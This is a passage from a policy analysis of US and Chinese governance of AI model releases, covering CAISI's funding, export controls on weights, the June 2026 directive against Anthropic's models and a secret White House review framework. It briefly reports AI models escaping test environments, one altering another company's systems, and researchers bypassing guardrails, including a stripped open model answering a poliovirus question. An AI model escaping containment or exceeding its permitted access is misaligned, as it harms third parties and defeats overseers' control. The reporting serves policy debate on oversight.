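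The June directive looks like a better test. Lawfare reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. But Z.ai must have started training the model before the directive, and the good publicity it got from the directive doesn't show that it gained users. A count of Anthropic customers who switched and stayed away after Anthropic restored access would be more convincing evidence.

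The effect on monitoring also depends on which kind of model the government restricts. Gomes's worry applies directly to closed models, because someone who loses one and downloads an open model moves from a monitored service to an unmonitored computer. Users of an American open model were never monitored. If they lose it, they might switch to a Chinese open model, which is equally unmonitored, or to a closed service, which is monitored. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud access at subsidized prices would keep more people under supervision, though not those determined to avoid it.

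Just Security's article focuses more on influence, arguing that restricting American open models would steer the world toward Chinese ones. But Chinese models took the lead in downloads while the US left open weights unrestricted, so price and quality explain that lead better than American policy. Still, a hospital that can't get an American model may well install a Chinese one such as Qwen. Its patient records would stay just as private, but a developer outside US authority would have decided how much to test the model on virology.

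### Weights published abroad

No American overseer can stop Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, from publishing weights. US rules can first act on a Chinese model at the company that hosts it, and they work best on businesses. Open Source For You reports that Chinese models handle 45% to 46% of the enterprise traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually interested in low prices, so the share is a poor guide to the whole market. All of that traffic still passes through a company that a US agency can give orders to, but the agency would have almost no effect on someone who has already downloaded the weights.

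Businesses that use free weights also tend to buy services related to them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy like that of the telecoms company Huawei, in which a developer gives the weights away, sells the related services, and profits from the dependence that follows. US rules can restrict those services even when the weights are free.

MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese models as for any others. MacCarthy sees access to the US market as the incentive to take part. That could work on a Chinese company that hopes to sell hosting or support to American businesses, but a company that mainly wants its weights to spread would lose less by refusing the tests.

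### What China's draft export controls exempt

The Chinese government can act before a Chinese company publishes its weights, a power US agencies lack. There were signs in 2026 that it might use this power. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the leaders of Chinese labs felt no pressure to close their models, but suggested that the consensus for openness was less durable than those leaders believed.

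On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until November 15 to comment. The ministry set out several exemptions in answers to reporters, which the news site iFeng (2026) published. The two rows on training data below come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

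| Activity or technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic license, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Access through an API (a connection for other software), website or app | Not an export of the model |
| Small version running on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
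| Restricted model installed locally abroad | Covered; easier licensing on the developer's own cloud |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export ban |
| Large model trained on China's "core data" | Export ban |
| Model trained on "important data", whatever its size | Restricted |

So the draft places few restrictions on the weights that worry American officials. It would still require a license for a new open release that contains restricted technology, and the government could later slow down licenses that are now meant to be automatic. Until the final list takes effect, companies must also register before exporting anything on it. The state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained open-source rights. Registration therefore gives Beijing advance notice of some releases that US agencies learn about only when they become public.

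### What cooperation between governments would add

If the US and China agreed on a limit, each could require its own developers to test for it, block a release that failed, and order its own hosting sites and cloud providers to remove any copies that were released anyway. They could also share secret intelligence about people trying to build weapons. A private body can't do any of this across a border. It can write the common release standard that Özcan and colleagues found missing, but an evaluator in California can't make a developer in Beijing follow it.

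Gomes would go further and set up an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would rely partly on chips that can prove what they have run, which would restore some control over copies that people already have. Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use are a serious obstacle. Another is the threat to civil liberties from computers that report what their owners do.

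The two governments are a long way from any such agreement. They set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. MacCarthy is hopeful because they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centers, and thinks they could also cooperate on AI as long as the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". But both governments treat abuse and scams as crimes, while China encourages companies to publish model weights. A deal would have to cover only the few abilities that both want to contain. Writing malicious code is one candidate, as China's draft ban suggests, and helping with biological weapons is probably another.

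Developers in other countries would remain free to publish weights. Two days after the June directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Qwen weights that Alibaba had already made public.

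## The arguments for and against a central government authority

No American overseer can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, but someone still has to decide about releases by American companies. The case for giving that decision to one central public authority runs roughly as follows:

1. A dangerous release can harm people who had no part in it, and nobody can reverse it.
2. Only a government can bind a developer that doesn't volunteer.
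3. Judging some of the risks takes classified information.
4. The public should be able to hold someone to account for a decision that affects everyone.
5. So a central government authority should decide which weights developers may publish.

Different people argue for different steps, and some of them would stop well short of the conclusion.

### Harm to people who had no part in the release

The hospital model in the test case would profit the company and benefit hospitals, but the victims of an engineered virus could be anywhere and would have had no chance to object. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue for government approval before release, whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights. They point out that governments usually act after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and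 passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. Mark and Scher worry mainly that a response after the fact may come too late for AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended, but the same reasoning applies to a pandemic that starts with a downloaded model.

These dangers justify blocking a release only if the release adds to them, and there is little evidence that it does. NTIA found too little in 2024, and Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that a government could ever gather enough. Lyons argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their own models can't predict when those models will make things up, so a government certificate would give people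 "a false sense of security".

Although Lyons is right that no test can certify a model as safe, a test can show that a model has a dangerous skill. An authority that could block releases would mostly need results of that kind.

Publishing a model's weights on thin evidence is also risky. In a hypothetical example, publishing the hospital model is worth $100 million in its first year, and an engineered outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. If publication adds a one in 1,000 chance of the outbreak, the expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the benefit. If it adds a one in 100,000 chance, the expected damage is $10 million, a tenth of the benefit. Current tests can't distinguish between those two chances. A three-month delay would cost about $25 million, which seems reasonable if someone uses the time to run a study that could settle the question. A permanent ban would be much harder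 to justify on the same evidence.

### Developers who don't volunteer

CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has strong technical staff, but neither AI companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to follow its findings. Some developers now want stronger oversight. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei endorsed binding tests in June 2026, with government power to block models that fail. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. MacCarthy would apply a similar system to open weights.

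Lyons replies that companies already police themselves. Anthropic's own tests showed that its Mythos model was good at exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the company held it back from the public and gave a small group of firms access to improve their defenses. Anthropic showed restraint, but other developers may not. Mythos was also a closed model, and according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic later released a public version with extra guardrails. Guardrails are much less effective on open-weight models, because users can remove them.

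A bigger difficulty is that American rules mostly bind American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. An approval system that delayed only American competitors could raise that share further.

Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China regulates too. Public-facing AI services there must pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. This is decent evidence that prior review and fast progress can coexist, but much weaker evidence that Chinese weights are safe. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, notes that regulators also check whether models fit "core socialist values". A review of what a service tells the Chinese public may not include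 a virology test.

The US could also act against Chinese developers. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* relays a report that the Commerce Department considered adding several of them to a trade blacklist, which would require Americans to get a license to use their software. Blacklisting would do little about private copies, but a private American body couldn't bind Alibaba either. Any American overseer would have limited control over foreign developers, so this limit is no reason to prefer a private one.

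### Secret information and outside scrutiny

The think tank IFP wants CAISI to use the government's own data, expertise and testing environments, including classified as well as public information. It expects CAISI to develop weapons evaluations with agencies such as the Department of Energy. A university that writes virology questions from published papers can't check them against what intelligence agencies know about people trying to make a weapon.

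However, secrecy also makes a bad test harder to detect. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out, for example, whether it failed because the question was flawed. If the questions and answers are secret, outside specialists can't catch such mistakes, and the developer can't see the evidence in order to contest it.

This became a practical problem in June 2026, when an executive order required three agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued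 in his letter that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had helped businesses avoid Chinese models with security vulnerabilities.

CAISI still publishes some assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, published after the pause began. The public therefore still gets some official findings about foreign open-weight models, but findings about American ones seem harder to find.

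Much of this secrecy looks avoidable. An agency can publish its methods and scores, withhold the dangerous questions, and let outsiders with security clearance check the rest. The need for classified information is a good reason to involve the government in testing, but it doesn't follow that the same agency should also decide which models may be released.

### Accountability and political control

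Government officials answer, at least indirectly, to voters, while companies answer to their owners and nonprofit evaluators to their boards and donors. Mark and Scher say an accountable approval system would need a law from Congress, clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. They propose these safeguards mainly so that the system would survive a legal challenge, but they would also let the public see who had blocked a model and why.

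CAISI's recent history has been very different. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns' former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to two White House officials. Transformer also found that the June directive against Anthropic's models came out of a struggle among people close to the president, and that CAISI's tests had little influence on it.

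This has some accountability, since voters elect the president but not the scientists at NIST. But voters can judge a decision only if they know who made it and on what evidence, and in June they had to rely on leaks to learn either.

A bill in Congress would write CAISI into law, which would make the office harder to abolish. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill wouldn't oblige anyone to act on CAISI's results, and how far Congress can protect an official from dismissal by the president is a separate constitutional question.

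### CAISI's staff, budget and output

A central authority would probably start from CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in 2026, so the office is the best available evidence of whether the government could do the work. It still relies on voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Almost everyone who has estimated the cost of the job thinks CAISI is underfunded. Its $15 million for 2026 includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. NIST's 2027 budget request to Congress would nearly double this, and estimates of the full need are several times higher.

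| Annual funding | What the figure represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding for 2026, the same as in the two previous years | FedScoop |
| $15 million | Total for 2026, including the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Amount in the House bill | FedScoop |
| $26 million | Estimated cost of a minimal version of the office | IFP |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 | NIST |
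| $84 million | Estimated cost of everything the administration's AI plan asks of it | IFP |
| About $100 million | Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor | FedScoop |

The 2027 request would also add 34 positions, with most of the scientists earning $143,913 or $169,279. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most government workers can earn. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because of this pay gap. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, lists six small teams, including one for chemical and biological risks, and none of them was hiring.

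NIST's target for 2027 is four published reports on leading models, or eight if Congress grants the increase. Z.ai alone released two notable models between June and August 2026, so even eight reports would leave a lot out. CAISI also does testing that it doesn't publish, so the number of reports is an imperfect measure of its work. But there are other signs of weakness. Transformer checked the technical documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, and found that they credit Britain's AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

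The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies running the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. IFP reports that the agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic gave selected companies access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff and has hired research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government can evidently build a good testing office if it pays for one, so CAISI's weakness looks more like a political choice than a limit on what public bodies can do.

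Paying for enough permanent experts may still be unrealistic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that hiring hundreds of specialists at market salaries would cost too much, and that the government should prepare to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis. This would help in an emergency, but routine tests before every major release require staff already in place. Experts on loan from AI companies would also sometimes have to judge the work of a past or future employer. A private body could offer higher salaries, but it would face the same conflict of interest.

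### Rules that arrive too late

Mark and Scher support government approval but concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency normally has to propose a rule, collect comments, respond to them, publish a final version and then defend it in court. Meanwhile, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in two to seven months. Even nonbinding guidance takes time. For example, the public has until February 22, 2027 to comment on CAISI's draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

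Governments can also act very quickly. The June directive took Anthropic's models offline almost at once, but the government issued it without public standards or public comment and soon reversed it. An agency can avoid delay by skipping these steps, but it is then more likely to make mistakes and play favorites.

Congress could ease this problem by setting the procedure and the list of dangerous abilities in advance, while leaving the agency free to update its tests. For example, a law might let the agency hold a release for 30 days, with the hold expiring unless the agency publishes its reasons for extending it. Private rule-writers might move faster, but a 30-day hold would be short enough to matter within a lag of a few months.

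### Leverage over what models say

Loesel mainly fears what a government might demand in return for approval. A company that can't earn money until officials approve its model has a strong incentive to please them. Officials might first require proof that the model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why its answers contradict federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a light registration requirement grew into a licensing system that covers political content.

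China's courts and politics differ enough from America's that this shows only what could happen. NIST's budget request offers a small American example. It includes $5 million for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That aim has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, but an office that could block releases might make it a condition of release.

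Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. That removes the threat but leaves the government unable to compel a developer that refuses. A better compromise might be a law that lists the only permitted grounds for blocking a model, such as biological weapons or hacking, and lets a court overturn a block made on any other grounds. Open-weight developers also have some protection already. Once they publish a model, the government has no further approval to withhold for it, and users can retrain it to express whatever views they like, whereas a closed developer could need approval for every update.

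### Who can afford to comply

Lyons also argues that approval systems protect large companies, which can afford tests and paperwork more easily than start-ups can. Lyons writes that economists weren't very surprised when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but accepts that Altman's concern about safety is sincere. Amodei's support for binding tests could likewise be sincere and still benefit Anthropic.

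A fixed evaluation cost is a greater burden on smaller projects. If a required evaluation cost the developer $1 million, it would have added about 18% to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on computing for V3. For R1, it would have cost more than three times as much as the extra training, which cost about $294,000.

Taxpayers could pay for the test, and $84 million a year for CAISI is a tiny fraction of what the industry spends. Compensating a start-up for delay is harder, because it may have only one product. An exemption for small developers would help, but a model as cheap and capable as R1 could then go untested.

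Competition would suffer most under a rule that was strict about publishing weights and lenient about selling access. The largest American AI companies mostly sell access to closed models, and free alternatives push down their prices. A fair test would measure open and closed models in the same way and treat them differently only where publication changes the risk.

### Measuring risk and restricting release

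These arguments support a government role in measuring risk much more strongly than a broad power to block releases. Classified information helps with measurement, and a testing office can use it without controlling what companies say or writing binding rules. The main obstacles to such an office are money and staff, and Britain has shown that a government can overcome them. AISI has no regulatory power, yet developers act as though its tests are worth having. A testing office needs only one legal power, to require access to weights before release, because the most careless developers are the least likely to volunteer them.

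The case for restricting release depends on the risk of irreversible harm and the need to bind developers who won't comply voluntarily. Those are strong reasons to give the power to some public authority, because no purely private body can stop a determined company. But slow rules, political pressure and harm to small competitors come mostly from restricting release, and CAISI's treatment in 2026 makes these problems hard to dismiss. They are reasons to keep the power narrow, with short holds, a fixed list of dangers, published reasons and a quick appeal. Separating the testers from the officials who decide would also help, so that nobody can adjust a virology score to fit a decision already made.

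For the hospital model, a government laboratory could run the virology tests and compare the results with those of Chinese open-weight models. If a Chinese model already gave the same help, there would be little reason to delay release. If the American model was well ahead, a delay of a few weeks or months would be reasonable while specialists studied whether it helped beginners with laboratory work, and the company could sell hospitals monitored access in the meantime. CAISI can currently run these tests only if the company agrees. It could warn the company and the White House about a bad result, but it has no power of its own to stop the company from publishing the weights the next day.

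## US government control of weights and releases since 2025

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has some power over model weights because it runs most US export controls. Since January 2025 the department has twice tried to apply those controls to AI models. The White House has set up a separate review of new models, which covers only closed ones.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Much of it dealt with chips, but it also created an export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, the classification covered a model's weights only if all of these were true:

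1. The developer had not published the weights.
2. Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
3. Training took at least as many operations as the most heavily trained published model.

The threshold therefore rose with the open models:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations used to train the largest published model

Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the fixed threshold applied. If Meta had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have been controlled. This is a simple form of marginal risk, but BIS measured it in training operations, so the release of a large, mediocre open model could have lifted the control on a smaller and far more capable closed one.

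A closed model built on published weights stayed outside the control if the company added no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was greater. BIS didn't think any existing model met the criteria yet, but it expected some to do so soon.

If a model met the criteria, a company needed a license to send the weights anywhere in the world. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, if they stored the weights securely. By default, BIS would deny applications for most other destinations. It also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, and it wasn't clear that foreign developers would hear about it.

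BIS did not control published weights because, in words that Gomes quotes, their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". If the hospital model in the test case had been above the threshold, the company would have needed a license to send the weights to one hospital in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. But the company could have published the same weights worldwide without a license.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, but it didn't complete the formal steps. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the federal regulations. GAO also decided that the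 announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. Companies with very large closed models were therefore still legally bound by the rule.

### The executive order of June 2026

What brought the government back to AI models was hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and on June 2 President Trump signed The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work roughly like this:

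1. The government tests a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with an eye to protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks helped persuade Trump to hold off on the order in May and dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. Sacks had left his job as White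 House AI czar two months earlier.

The benchmarks cover only hacking, so the hospital model could get a record virology score and still not count as a covered frontier model.

The 30-day limit also doesn't cap the time before public release. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, the period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, and the order sets no deadline for releasing it to the public after that. The order doesn't define a trusted partner either. Limiting access to a few partners for a long time could be useful for a model that will later be published, since it would resemble the staged release that Anthony Barrett proposed to NTIA. But it could also keep a model off the market indefinitely without anyone having to justify a ban.

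The order ends its section on new models by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing them.

### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license for access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, the company switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its public version with added safeguards, for everyone.

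The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Nobody knew of an earlier one aimed at a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

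The legal basis looks weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, and Commerce had never used it to cover every foreign person.

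More basically, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. A bill now in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power already. Commerce could reply that customers can train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly do this, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

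Export law applies more clearly to weights, because a person who receives the weights has the technology itself. But the regulations exclude technology that is already published, which leaves a gap for open models. Commerce would therefore have to write to the hospital company before the weights were published, and the company could then raise free-speech objections that a chip exporter can't.

The two available accounts of the evidence behind the directive don't match. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company warned senior officials that researchers had bypassed Fable's guardrails and could use the model to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor,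 already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government could have rebutted its claims by publishing its own evidence. If Anthropic was right, the directive failed the marginal risk test that NTIA had recommended two years earlier, because it removed an ability that people could get elsewhere.

The government then lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let a list of trusted partners it had approved use Mythos 5, but it kept Fable blocked, even though Fable had more safeguards. In the letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the partners. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. DW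 reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week before the controls were lifted, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Commerce eased the block on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Chief executive Sam Altman said the government had requested the change, which he called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

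OpenAI waited 12 days, though it had received no directive and no law required it to wait. The delay did the company little harm because it could start selling the model as soon as it got clearance. A similar request would do the hospital company about as little harm, and there would be more reason to make it because published weights can't be recalled.

### A review that nobody can read

On August 4, the White House showed its completed review framework to a handful of companies. TechCentral.ie lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings.

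Their accounts, gathered by Axios, describe a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The government has 30 days to review a model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limits on which employees can use it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) adds that companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, will run the review.

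The framework exempts open models, and Axios found that it also rules out reading any part of it as a restriction on them after their release. But Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, suggests that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. A day after the meeting, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were already considering including them.

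The secrecy gives an advantage to the companies included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that groups on both left and right want the text published. Some companies that work with open weights told Fortune they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public records request. He argues that the agencies can't claim executive privilege over a final decision. The government could explain who has to submit a model, when, and what happens next while keeping the hacking benchmarks classified.

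The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### Reasons for exempting open models

The White House hasn't explained the exemption, but others have suggested reasons. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would be ineffective, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. TechCentral.ie suggests that the aim is to keep American companies competitive with Chinese ones. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which began when officials talked about restricting Chinese open models. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen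 Huang, had been in Washington the week before.

The argument about removable safeguards is weak, because under the June order the government measures a model's hacking ability, which doesn't depend on its safeguards. The 30 days would also give defenders time to fix the flaws a model can find, and they need that time more before an open release than a closed one.

Competition with China is a better reason for exempting open weights, but it's easy to overstate. A 30-day review would delay an American company by a month when it may have no lead to spare. However, the review is voluntary, so Alibaba and DeepSeek are unlikely to take part whatever the framework covers. Fortune points out that the exemption excludes the models that most worry US officials, but a voluntary review that included open weights would probably miss most of them too.

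Supporters of the exemption could make a stronger argument. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed ones in December. If officials have already reviewed closed models that are better at hacking, they would learn little from reviewing a weaker open model six months later, and defenders would already have been warned. This argument holds only while American open models stay behind, and only for the skills that officials test in closed models, so it doesn't cover virology, which the order's benchmarks leave out.

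MacCarthy gives an example of how the exemption could fail. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, so the exemption could let that version skip the review. MacCarthy also mentions that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, escaped its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

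A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is a reason to test open-weight models before release, though it doesn't show that the answer was correct or more useful than a search engine.

### Whether the review is voluntary

Several groups that usually disagree about regulation think the government now licenses the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a "de facto licensing system". *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the June directive as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get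 approval.

Their case runs as follows:

1. The government showed in June that it could take a model off the market within about a day.
2. It did so on grounds that no company could have checked in advance.
3. A developer that ignores a government request therefore risks losing its product.
4. OpenAI, which got such a request two weeks later, complied with it.
5. So companies now need the government's permission, whatever the order calls it.

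Just Security's article on the order offers a different explanation, that companies join because the system protects their position. The administration couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. But the administration can offer the largest companies something they want, such as a role in writing the rules and choosing who gets early access. Altman's "bad news" suggests that OpenAI wasn't pleased with this particular request, but a company can object to a short delay and still favor the system that produced it.

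The third step is the weakest part of the licensing argument because it rests on a single case. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and a company on better terms with the administration might have received only a phone call. But a threat only has to be believable to work. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials and the developer agreed about a model. The developer could in theory release it anyway, and the government's response would be the best test of whether the review is voluntary.

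For the few companies with the most capable closed models, this is in practice nearly the same as licensing. In some ways it is worse, because an ordinary licensing law gives applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. The framework doesn't cover the hospital company's model, however, and no official has to see the virology results. The company's only federal risk is a letter like the one Anthropic received.

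### Speed, consistency and technical judgment

The June directive was one of several quick government actions in 2026. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted less than two weeks, and the agencies finished the review framework within days of their 60-day deadline. But the government skipped public comment each time, and the models involved were closed, so their developers could switch them off.

The government did much worse on consistency. In 13 months it abandoned a rule on the grounds that it would stifle innovation, promised not to license models, restricted two of them, and lifted the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as recurring flip-flopping. A change of mind can be a good sign if new evidence prompted it, but here Anthropic's promise to look for and address security risks mostly repeated what it said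 it was already doing. Commerce didn't explain why it had singled out Anthropic when, according to the company, rival models could do the same thing.

The measures with the most effect were the least public. The diffusion rule had a numerical threshold, written exceptions and a comment period, but the government never enforced it. The June directive was a private letter that became public because Bloomberg published it four days later. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, describes the problem as enormous government power over frontier models with no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

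The government's technical decisions are harder to judge because it has published so little of the evidence, but its process doesn't inspire much confidence. Under the diffusion rule, exporters could rely on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), according to *The Parting Blow* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce reportedly acted on a tip from another company. By Anthropic's account, the US government had spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so some officials could have assessed the tip.

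The Brennan Center also has doubts about the new review because the order gives the Treasury a leading role. The Treasury knows a lot about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks.

### Bills before Congress

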